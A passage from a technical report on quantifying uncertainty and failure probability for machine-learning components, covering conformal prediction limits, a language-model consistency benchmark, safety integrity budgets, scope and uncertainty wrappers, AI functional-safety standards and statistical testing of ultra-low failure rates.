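The argument does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the model is good. A poor model makes larger errors and therefore gets wider intervals, but its coverage is still at least 90 percent. With too few calibration stops, the intervals become infinitely wide. With eight stops, for example, the method needs the ninth smallest error, which does not exist.

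*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) points out that the 90 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs and their outcomes. With 99 calibration stops, coverage on later trips varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The engineer has only one set, so her actual coverage could easily be 87 percent.

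The guarantee still holds with noisy inputs if the noise is the same in calibration and in use. On the residential street, where the line fitted to displayed speeds has a scatter of 1.8 metres, a large calibration set gives intervals of ±2.9 metres. The recorded errors include the speedometer's error, so the engineer does not need to know its size. If she calibrates with a perfect speedometer and the exact rule y = 2x*, every calibration error is zero and her intervals have no width. When she then uses an ordinary speedometer, the intervals will almost never contain the outcome.

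Noise in the recorded outcomes makes the intervals too wide. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) explains that noise that spreads out the calibration outcomes raises the threshold, so the intervals cover the true outcomes more often than the target rate. If the measured stopping distances on the street had an independent error of 1 metre, the intervals would grow to ±3.4 metres and cover 94 percent of the true distances.

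### Why coverage at every input is impossible to guarantee

A driver in fog would want 90 percent coverage for her own conditions, and ideally for her exact input. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for an exact input without assumptions about the distribution. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, a method that guarantees coverage at almost every input, for every possible distribution, must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input value that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Each exact value of a continuous quantity such as speed normally has zero probability.

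*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof. Applied to the car, it compares two worlds that are identical except at one exact speed, such as 10.3714… m/s with all its decimals. In the first world, cars at this speed need about 21 metres to stop. In the second, they need anything from 0 to 1,000 metres, all equally likely. The test stops have zero probability of including that exact speed, so they look the same in both worlds, and the method must produce the same intervals in both.

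In the second world, 90 percent coverage at this speed requires intervals with an average length of at least 900 metres. The method must therefore give equally long intervals in the first world, where a few metres would do. The 1,000 metres was arbitrary, so the same argument works for a million metres, and no finite average length is enough.

A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because the argument applies to any procedure that uses only the data. An engineer also needs an assumption that excludes the second world. Real brakes do not behave wildly at one isolated speed, so she can reasonably assume that stopping distance changes smoothly. She can then achieve coverage at each input as the data grow. If she assumes a straight line with normal noise of constant size, the textbook interval for a new outcome has exact coverage at every input, even with few data. These guarantees depend on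 the assumptions, which a patch of ice on one stretch of road may violate.

### Guarantees for groups

A natural compromise is to require 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of trips. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its trips. With normal errors, these intervals are 71 percent wider than ordinary 90 percent intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that a method that must guarantee this coverage for every possible group of that size can do essentially no better than this kind of solution, because there are too many ways to choose a group.

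Guarantees become useful when the engineer lists the groups in advance. If she calibrates fog and clear weather separately, each has at least 90 percent coverage. However, each threshold is then based on less data. Of 1,000 calibration stops, the fog threshold may use only the 50 that were in fog. The guarantee for fog is also an average, so coverage could still be poor in fog at night.

Groups can also overlap. In the method of Barber and colleagues, a trip on a foggy night gets the largest threshold among the listed groups it belongs to. This keeps the coverage guarantee for every listed group that exceeds the minimum size. The intervals stay reasonably short if the list is simple compared with the amount of calibration data, but the impossibility result applies again if the list is rich enough. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles families of groups, including ones that depend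 on the outcome. Its expected worst error in coverage shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d measures the complexity of the family and n is the number of calibration cases. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many cases.

Other methods add assumptions to get closer to individual coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes Zhang and Candès's method, which assumes that the error scores follow a mixture of distributions. The newer bounds in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* do not depend on the model, but the practical version needs an estimator with a known limit on its error.

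When inputs are noisy, intervals can have the right coverage at every reading but still cover too few outcomes at some true input values. On the residential street, the ±2.9 metre intervals cover 90 percent of outcomes at each displayed speed. Among cars truly travelling at 12 m/s, they cover only 80 percent, and at 14 m/s only 63 percent, because the fitted line underestimates the stopping distances of fast cars. Coverage above 90 percent for cars near the street's average speed offsets this shortfall. Calibrating by displayed speed doesn't reveal these differences, so an engineer needs a reference instrument that records the true speeds.

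### Changed conditions

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose the engineer calibrates her intervals on the residential street and then uses them on the faster road, where cars with the same display need 2 metres more on average. Her 90 percent intervals cover only 70 percent of outcomes there.

A common remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases whose readings occur often in the new conditions. This works if the distribution of outcomes for a given reading is unchanged, but here it has changed. On the street, the errors have the same distribution at every displayed speed, so reweighting does not change the threshold and coverage stays at 70 percent.

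Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, studies a different assumption, that the sensor's readings keep the same distribution for a given true outcome and context, such as the weather. This assumption holds on the faster road. The engineer can subtract the variance of the speedometer's error from the variance of the displayed speeds to work out the distribution of true speeds there, then correct the predictions without observing any stops on that road.

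Choi tested the idea on 7,344 hourly air quality records, using five cheap sensors to predict the logarithm of the carbon monoxide concentration measured by a reference instrument. When Choi selected test cases so that the sensors' behaviour stayed stable, 90 percent intervals had 88.5 percent coverage with reweighting and 90.1 percent with the correction. The table shows the results when the test cases were selected by date instead.

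| Method | Weekdays to weekends | Spring to autumn | One year to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adjustment | 86.7% | 75.1% | 43.7% |
| reweighting by inputs | 88.7% | 73.3% | 45.1% |
| stable-sensor correction | 89.4% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| recalibration on new outcomes | 89.2% | 89.9% | 88.6% |

From spring to autumn, the correction made coverage worse. Only recalibration on outcomes from the new period brought coverage close to 90 percent in all three comparisons, and in the year-to-year comparison its intervals were 3.5 times as long as the unadjusted ones. The sensors may have drifted, as the data set's documentation reports, but Choi notes that the results cannot distinguish drift from other causes, such as a poor model or a change in weather within each context. Matching the new readings does not identify the cause either, because a wrong correction can match them too.

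The correction can lower coverage even when its assumption holds. Choi calculated the coverage for a sensor whose signal is a quarter the size of its noise, using 2,000 new readings to estimate the mean and variance of the new outcomes. Coverage was 83.9 percent instead of 90, even with no change in conditions. Raising the number of calibration cases from 1,500 to 96,000 moved coverage only from 83.6 to 83.8 percent, because the error comes from estimating the change in conditions.

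### A correct total with incorrect parts

Outcomes test the total uncertainty, and different combinations of parts can produce the same total. Suppose a manufacturer learns a separate slope for each of many car models, so that the slope errors vary between cases. The true standard deviations are 1 m/s for the speedometer and 0.3 for the slope, as before. The engineer believes they are 1.5 m/s and 0.2. At 10 m/s, the correct variance is 4 + 9 + 0.09, and the engineer's is 9 + 4 + 0.09. Both equal 13.09, so counting misses at 10 m/s cannot reveal the two mistakes.

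The mistakes appear when conditions change, because the slope's contribution grows with speed and the speedometer's does not. The table treats stopping distances as normally distributed.

| Conditions | Correct standard deviation (m) | Stated standard deviation (m) | Coverage of the stated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 10 m/s | 3.6 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 20 m/s | 6.3 | 5.0 | 81% |
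| 10 m/s, speedometer error halved | 3.2 | 2.5 | 81% |

In the last row, the manufacturer has fitted a better speedometer and the engineer has halved her figure for its error. Her intervals were correct before the improvement and are too narrow after it.

She can check the parts by changing one source of uncertainty at a time. Test stops at exactly known speeds remove the input uncertainty, and the remaining errors show whether her figure for the slope is right. Tests at several speeds also help, because the two contributions grow differently with speed.

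Wager and colleagues tested the total uncertainty and two of its parts separately. Their Bayesian network used Monte Carlo dropout and output a variance for the outcome noise. They repeated the test with ten random splits of the data.

| Uncertainty used for the intervals | Average coverage gap | Typical standard deviation (K) |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.039 | 123 |
| outcome noise alone | 0.055 | 117 |
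| model uncertainty alone | 0.256 | 36 |

The total uncertainty had the best calibration, and intervals based on model uncertainty alone were much too narrow. Neither result shows whether the estimate of model uncertainty was correct. Outcomes contain noise, so even a perfect estimate of model uncertainty would give intervals that miss too many of them. The total's calibration is a weak check because model uncertainty contributes only about 8 percent of the total variance. Doubling its standard deviation would widen the total by only 12 percent, and removing it would narrow the total by 4 percent.

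Other figures in the study suggest that the model part was too small. The network's root-mean-square error was 156 K, compared with 123 K for a Gaussian process on the same data. Noise cannot account for more than the better model's error, so almost two fifths of the network's squared error was avoidable. The noise output probably absorbed some of the network's own error, as learned variances tend to do, although Wager and colleagues conclude that it reliably captures the noise in the data. If it did absorb model error, the intervals would work for similar materials but could fail for unfamiliar ones, where the model's error grows and the noise may not.

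### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers can also test whether a system gives correct answers consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 language models on 544 elementary questions, many of them about pictures, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered every question in a family correctly on repeated tries for 85.8 percent of families, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

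*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a family of four questions counts only if all 16 answers, four for each question, are right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, it would get all 16 answers right in 70 percent of families, but it did so in 92.4 percent. Its errors therefore cluster in certain families, much as wrong steps cluster in certain runs of an agent.

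A low family score can have two causes, which the score does not distinguish. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates stability across repeated runs of the same prompt from stability across versions that differ only in irrelevant details. A model that errs at random on 1 percent of all answers would pass 85 percent of families. A model that never changes its answer to a given question, but always gets one of the four versions wrong in 15 percent of families, would also pass 85 percent. Only the second model is sensitive to the version of the question.

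According to Faisal, the versions keep the underlying logic but may change the wording, the objects or the layout, so they are not strictly equivalent inputs either. Counting mugs in a new arrangement is a new visual task, whereas rewording a question about the same picture should leave the answer unchanged. The exam shows that small changes and repetition together cause failures on tasks that a model can usually do, but it doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself on two phrasings of one question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so many of the failures probably began with a wrong inference about the picture.

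The error rates do not apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, so the questions were easy for people but not trivial.

The exam's scores also don't measure calibration, since they record only whether each answer is right, not the probability the model assigned to it. A model that gave every answer a 97 percent probability and got 97 percent right would be calibrated over the whole exam, even if it failed one family in seven. A model that always gave the same wrong answer with 99 percent confidence would be consistent but badly calibrated.

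Adding stated probabilities would allow only a coarse calibration test, because Astra would get only about 12 of the 544 questions wrong in one pass. Repeating the questions would add answers but few new kinds of error. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the exam's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, which treats the 136 families as the independent cases. With 136 cases, a score of 92.4 percent has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

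## How is uncertainty turned into a failure probability?

A failure probability is the chance, per use or per hour, that a system's output leads to a specified unsafe event. When both the speed and the slope are uncertain, the car has an 8.8 percent chance of needing more than 25 metres to stop, but this is not a failure probability. To get one, an engineer has to specify the unsafe event, here a collision, and work out how often an uncertain output would lead to it.

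A wide predictive distribution need not make collisions more likely. Suppose θ is exactly 2, the display shows 10 m/s, and the car starts braking at the distance that leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting the obstacle. That distance is 26.2 metres if the speedometer error is 1 m/s and 32.4 metres if it is 2 m/s, so the car with the worse speedometer brakes earlier and runs the same risk. But if the engineer believes the error is 1 m/s when it is 2 m/s, the car brakes at 26.2 metres and the risk rises to about 6 percent.

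### From errors per obstacle to accidents per hour

Some errors do more harm than others. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and car engineers, compares two mistakes a pedestrian detector can make. Missing a pedestrian may kill someone, while detecting one who isn't there makes the car brake unnecessarily. An ordinary error rate counts both mistakes equally, so a safety engineer needs a separate rate for each.

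The failure rate per hour also depends on how often the system meets a situation in which it can err. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that gets one obstacle in 1,000 wrong. In a city, where a car meets about one obstacle a minute, the detector makes 0.06 errors per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it makes 0.001 errors per hour. Tests usually measure errors per image instead of per obstacle, and a camera may take dozens of images of the same obstacle. Successive images can share an error, so the error rate per image does not determine the rate per obstacle.

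Other parts of the car may prevent an error from causing harm. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, distinguish a faulty perception unit from a failure of the whole system. If perception is the only part that can cause a failure, then

P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure | faulty)

Suppose that one in ten of the city errors would lead to a collision if nothing intervened, and that a radar catches 99 percent of those. The collision rate is then 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.01 per hour, or one collision in about 17,000 hours. The 99 percent must be the radar's success rate on obstacles that the camera got wrong, which may be lower than its success rate on obstacles in general.

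### A share of the failure budget

Safety engineers usually start from an acceptable failure probability for the whole system and divide it among the parts. IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail at most once in 10 demands, and a SIL 4 function at most once in 10,000. Engineers traditionally allocate this failure probability to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating a learned component as a statistical model and allocating part of the same failure probability to it.

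Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number X. The values follow one bell curve for left objects, with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L, and another for right objects. The system answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z. Suppose the dangerous error is to call a left object "right". Its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

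The system estimates the mean and standard deviation from a sample, so both are uncertain. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a pessimistic confidence limit, which the true value exceeds with probability γ. They count α + 2γ toward the allowed failure probability, as if the system always failed when either limit was wrong. For SIL 1, they divide the total of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the classifier, and split the classifier's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125 for each limit. They acknowledge that treating γ as the probability that the true value lies outside its limit requires a Bayesian interpretation and a suitable prior.

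The threshold reflects the disadvantage of a small sample. The table is for left objects with an estimated mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and right objects with a true mean of 5 and standard deviation of 1. Each row uses the full 0.05.

| Knowledge of left objects | Threshold z | Right objects called "left" |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 1.6 | 0.04% |
| sample of 100 | 2.6 | 0.7% |
| sample of 10 | 4.8 | 42% |

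With only ten left objects, the system stays within its budget for the dangerous error by making the harmless one almost half the time. The method is also very conservative. The engineer counts 5 percent against the budget for the dangerous error, but if she instead averages over the posterior, starting from a standard flat prior, its probability is about 0.6 percent with 100 objects and less than 0.1 percent with ten.

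None of this covers misspecification. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the bell curves are correct. At SIL 4, the threshold would lie about four standard deviations from the mean even if the engineer knew both parameters exactly, and a sample of 100 gives almost no information about the curve's shape that far out. Braband and Schäbe pose the harder case, with labelled points in two dimensions and no known model, as a research challenge. The task is to find assumptions that support a safety argument and that someone can check in practice.

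The share of the failure budget that a learned component can use also depends on the target failure rate. According to Delseny and colleagues, the loss of a function such as flight control in large transport aircraft must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single failure may cause it. They conclude that if a model's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, an independent protection has to filter its errors, and more careful software engineering will not help. If the two are similar, the budget has to cover both the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults. If the model's error rate is far lower, the engineering faults matter most and existing standards are enough.

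### Are a fixed network's errors random?

A fixed network with no random steps always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are repeatable. Engineers call such errors systematic, as opposed to random failures such as a relay wearing out at an unpredictable time. Because software errors are systematic, safety standards set no probability targets for software and require careful development instead. This seems to imply that a budget for random failures should not include the network's errors.

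*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a fault causes harm only when an input activates it, which happens with some probability. Suppose a network misses every stop sign whose upper half is covered in snow. If one in 5,000 of the stop signs that a fleet of cars encounters looks like that, the fleet misses one stop sign in 5,000, even though nothing inside the network is random.

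The reply justifies a probability, but that probability describes the network and its surroundings together, so it would be higher in snowy Norway than in Portugal. It is also an average over the fleet, so a driver with a snow-covered sign at the end of her street may be in danger every morning until the snow melts. Reading the sign again would not help her, though it might if the error came from random sensor noise. The probability also does not apply when someone alters signs to deceive the network, because the inputs are then no longer a random sample of traffic.

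### Model fit, input quality and scope

Kläs and Vollmer divided the uncertainty of a learned component into three parts in 2018. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes them as the layers of an onion.

The innermost layer is model fit, the error that comes from the limits of the learned model. It is broader than what this report calls model uncertainty, because Kläs includes irreducible error, which is outcome noise. The next layer is data quality, the additional error from poor input, such as a dark or out-of-focus image. The outer layer is scope compliance, the probability that the system is working inside its application scope. Kläs gives the example of a scope consisting of all valid traffic signs in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A car can leave this scope by crossing a border or by still being in use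 in 2017, when Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs.

Tests can measure the first two layers, if the test data represent the scope. They cannot measure how the system performs outside it, because there are endlessly many ways to be outside and no representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst, that the system always fails there. The law of total probability then gives

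p(unsafe) ≤ p(failure in scope) × (1 − p(out of scope)) + p(out of scope)

Suppose a sign detector fails once in every 10,000 in-scope uses, and one use in 1,000 is out of scope. The bound is 0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.001, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. Cutting the in-scope failure rate tenfold lowers the bound only to 1.01 × 10⁻³, and eliminating in-scope failures would still leave it at 10⁻³. Reducing out-of-scope uses to one in 10,000, with the original detector, lowers it to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

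Assuming that the model always fails out of scope is often too pessimistic. A detector trained in Germany would recognise many French stop signs. If it failed on only a tenth of the uses out of scope, the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.1 × 10⁻³, but the engineer has no test to support that figure of one tenth. She could collect images in France and add the country to the scope, which would move those uses from the second term of the bound to the first.

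The probability of being out of scope is hard to estimate. Kläs and colleagues estimate it from records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed, combined with deliberately pessimistic expert judgement, and their estimate rises with time. They note that statistics alone are usually not enough to estimate it, so the largest term in a numerical safety argument may rest mainly on expert opinion.

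### A budget for missed stop signs

In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a detector may miss at most 0.2 percent of stop signs without giving a warning, and this must be shown with 99.99 percent confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, 0.2 percent would be 200 misses, but the detector must have fewer than 149 to reach that confidence. The table shows the miss rate that tests must rule out as considerations are added to the calculation row by row.

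| Consideration | Highest acceptable miss rate in scope |
|---|---|
| tests alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are out of scope | 0.15% |
| a monitor detects 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| a location check detects 49.5% of the uses out of scope | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The 30 percent is a lower confidence limit. In the example, the monitor detects 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5 percent, and the limit is lower because the sample is small. The limits on misses and on detection can each be wrong, so the combined claim holds with 99.98 percent confidence rather than 99.99 percent.

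Label errors have a large effect because each one could hide a miss. If someone labelled an image of a stop sign "no sign" and the detector also reports no sign, the test counts that as correct. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss, so one wrong label in 1,000 uses up half of the original 0.2 percent.

The calculation can include the location check because satellite positioning reliably shows when a car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues also recommend programs that flag unusual inputs, but they doubt that a numerical argument can count their benefit. An engineer can measure how often such a program raises a false alarm on inputs in scope, but not what share of all out-of-scope inputs it would catch, for the same reason that she cannot test the detector on those inputs.

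### Uncertainty wrappers

Misses are more likely on a rainy night than on a clear day, so a single average miss rate is inaccurate for both. An uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a second model that uses the quality of the current input to estimate the probability of an error.

Kläs explains that the two tasks should be separate because a network trained to identify signs will tend to ignore low resolution, which is a good reason to doubt a classification but doesn't help identify the sign. Separate estimation is especially useful for images because an engineer rarely has a distribution over the sharp scenes that could have produced a blurred photograph. For a speedometer, by contrast, she can propagate a known error distribution through the model.

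A simple wrapper can use a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions. Suppose the questions are about rain and darkness, and separate test images give these results.

| Conditions | Share of signs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 80% | 0.05% |
| rain by day | 15% | 0.4% |
| rain at night | 5% | 5% |

The miss rate is 0.35 percent overall and 14 times as high on rainy nights. While the car is driving, the wrapper reads the rain sensor and the clock, finds the matching group and reports that group's miss rate, or an upper confidence limit on it. If the car slows down whenever the reported rate exceeds 1 percent, it slows down at one sign in 20, and the misses without a warning fall to 0.1 percent of all signs.

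The groups separate images only by the conditions the questions cover, so low sun or a dirty lens could raise the miss rate on a dry day and the wrapper would still report 0.05 percent. Rare conditions also have few test images, so the limits on their miss rates are loose. Kläs suggests adding artificial rain or darkness to existing images, but the network may not react to artificial rain as it does to real rain. These miss rates already include the effect of blur, so adding a separate allowance for blur would count it twice.

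### Uncertainty about the safety argument

The engineer may also doubt her own figures, wondering whether the test drives included enough rain or whether the miss rate was the right thing to measure. Unlike a wrapper's estimate, this doubt does not change with every image. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) calls it assurance uncertainty, and the term includes not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the rate that will occur in operation.

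The two rates can differ even if every test result is correct, for example when fog is more common on the road than in the test images. Adding a million images with the same share of fog would narrow the confidence interval around the test rate but would not remove this difference.

Engineers use an assurance argument to link a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe" to evidence through a chain of smaller claims. Burton and Herd adapt a method of looking for doubt in the stated context, the evidence and the inferences between them. For a pedestrian detector, the context includes a description of the streets where it will work. The evidence may be a test of a program that flags unusual images, but that test is weak evidence if nobody can say precisely which images are unusual. An inference could fail if the detector passes tests for sensor noise but its dangerous errors have another cause.

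They also rank doubts by how far numbers can express them, following the economist Sheila Dow. Variance measures random variation, and a confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from a limited sample. The completeness of the evidence is harder to quantify, and it is largely a matter of judgement whether anyone understands the situation well enough to list the possible outcomes. Their remedies include restricting where the system operates, continuing to collect observations after release, and simplifying the task. For example, a car that must avoid every obstacle, human or not, does not need a complete definition of a pedestrian.

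Rueß and Burton warn that the usual methods for putting a probability on the argument as a whole can give implausible results. They describe an alternative in which engineers search for specific reasons why the argument might fail and try to remove each one. Putting a probability on the argument also limits what an engineer can claim from a worst-case calculation like the scope bound. If she is 99 percent sure that her argument is sound, and assumes certain failure if it isn't, she can't claim a failure probability below 1 percent, however good her test results are.

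### What do the standards require?

The target failure probability for a learned component comes from a hazard analysis of the whole function, as it would for conventional electronics. As of late 2026, the main documents on AI and functional safety do not set a general target for learned components.

In December 2024, ISO published PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise from a function's limits even when nothing is broken. Developers who follow PAS 8800 must derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the quality of its data, analyse its possible errors, test it, monitor it in use and present an assurance argument. PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Developers have to follow it only if a contract or a regulator requires it.

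For other industries, the current document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). As a technical report, it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps develop safety functions.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains how TR 5469 classifies AI systems by usage level and technology class. Usage levels run from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where it is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it. Conventional methods of reducing risk are therefore sufficient at level D. Technology classes describe whether existing safety standards can guide the AI's development fully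 (class I), partly (class II) or not at all (class III).

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have three parts. The first is titled "Requirements", and TR 5469 contains no requirements. The other two offer guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October, so its draft requirements may change before publication.

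### A hydrogen leak with an independent shutdown

Flehmig and colleagues designed a warning system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen becomes flammable in air at a concentration of 4 percent, and a leak in a closed room can reach that level quickly. Existing sensors show only the current concentration. The new system forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can start ventilation or reduce the fuel flow in time.

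Seven neural networks each estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings. A Gaussian process then uses the average of their estimates to predict the concentration at each point in the room, with an interval around each prediction. The training and test data came from 32 experiments and simulations of leaks in an open-ended channel, not in a ship.

The forecast therefore depends on an uncertain input, but the Gaussian process treats the average leak rate as exact. The spread among the seven networks can trigger a warning, yet it never widens the forecast's intervals. The forecast's average error is 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen with the true leak rate and 2.5 points with the estimated rate. Flehmig and colleagues consider the increase acceptable, but 2.5 points is a large error for a system that must warn people about a 4 percent limit.

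The networks also severely underestimate leaks above 1 gram per second, where training data are scarce, so the forecast is too low when the danger is greatest. Running the Gaussian process once for each network's estimate would include the spread of those estimates in the forecast with little extra computation, but it would not correct an underestimate shared by all seven networks.

The intervals looked wider than necessary in a test on four leaks that were not in the training data. The 95 percent intervals contained 99 percent of the readings, and the 50 percent intervals contained 88 percent. But this test appears to have used the true leak rates, so it does not show how well the intervals perform when the networks underestimate a large leak.

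These weaknesses are tolerable because the forecast is only advice. A separate shutdown system, built from conventional electronics, closes the valves automatically when the sensors measure 4 percent hydrogen, whatever the AI predicts. Flehmig and colleagues intend the design to meet usage level D, and say that a trained model cannot reach the very low failure rates that safety functions need. Braband and Schäbe similarly recommend using a simpler system with the necessary SIL to block dangerous actions.

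Suppose one refuelling in 1,000 has a leak that would reach the flammable limit, and the shutdown fails in one of every 1,000 such leaks. The probability of an uncontrolled leak is then one in a million per refuelling. The engineer can defend that figure without knowing how accurate the forecast is, because she does not lower it for leaks that operators stop early.

Her calculation still assumes that the AI does not make matters worse. An operator who would have started the ventilation when a sensor reading rose might wait because the forecast looks reassuring, and the shutdown would then have to stop more leaks than she allowed for. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensors, so if the sensor nearest the leak reads too low, the forecast may be too low and the shutdown may close the valves too late.

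## How small a failure probability can the evidence support?

In the hydrogen example, the shutdown system fails in one of every 1,000 leaks. An engineer can support a figure like this by simulating leaks and counting failures. If the true failure probability were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 leaks would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so seeing none is good evidence that the true probability is lower. For a system that must fail less than once in 100 million hours, this method would take too long to be practical.

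### The rule of three

Suppose a system runs continuously and fails independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. It then survives n hours with probability e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A test of n hours without a failure supports a failure rate below 3/n per hour at 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a test less than 5 percent of the time. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about 34 years.

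Braband and Schäbe give the same 3 × 10⁸ hours as the minimum for justifying SIL 4 by past use alone, and 3 × 10⁶ hours, about 340 years, for SIL 1. They add that even these totals are hard to reach in practice. The rule also applies to miles. In lecture slides, Strigini cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND that showing a rate of about one death per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years of non-stop driving to cover that distance.

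The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate of 3/n or higher would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent is also the probability that the rate is below 3/n, but only for someone who considered all rates equally plausible before the test.

To have a good chance of passing the test, the manufacturer needs a system much safer than the claimed rate. A system with a failure rate of exactly one per 10⁸ hours has only a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that rate, while one that is ten times safer has a 74 percent chance. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the test has to run more than 50 percent longer.

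### Representative use, an unchanged system and recognised failures

The test conditions have to resemble the conditions the claim covers. If 5 percent of the 3 × 10⁸ test hours are in fog, those hours alone can only support a claim that the failure rate in fog is below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 20 times the bound from all the test hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the same program can have very different reliability for different users, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

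Evidence from one environment may count partly toward another if the new environment is probably no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 80 percent sure that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season, and 90 percent sure that summer is no worse than winter. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence about summer driving as about 120 failure-free summer scenarios.

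Their figures for the assessor's minimum confidence look slightly too high. With 200 clean summer scenarios and none in winter, they report at least 84.4 percent confidence that the summer failure probability is below one in 1,000. But an assessor could hold all the stated beliefs while initially assigning an 80 percent chance to a summer failure probability of exactly one in 10,000 and a 20 percent chance to one just over one in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after the 200 clean scenarios would be only 82.7 percent.

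The system also has to stay the same for the evidence to apply. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. Retraining a network can change all of its parameters, so hours driven with the old network are evidence about a different system.

Finally, the limit of 3/n assumes that every failure is recorded. If the records include only a share s of failures, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λsn) and the limit becomes 3/(sn), so missing half the failures doubles it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe why s may be hard to find. They consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it brakes and no collision follows, it may have prevented one or braked for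 no reason, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The paper also shows that counting failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use the counts cautiously.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

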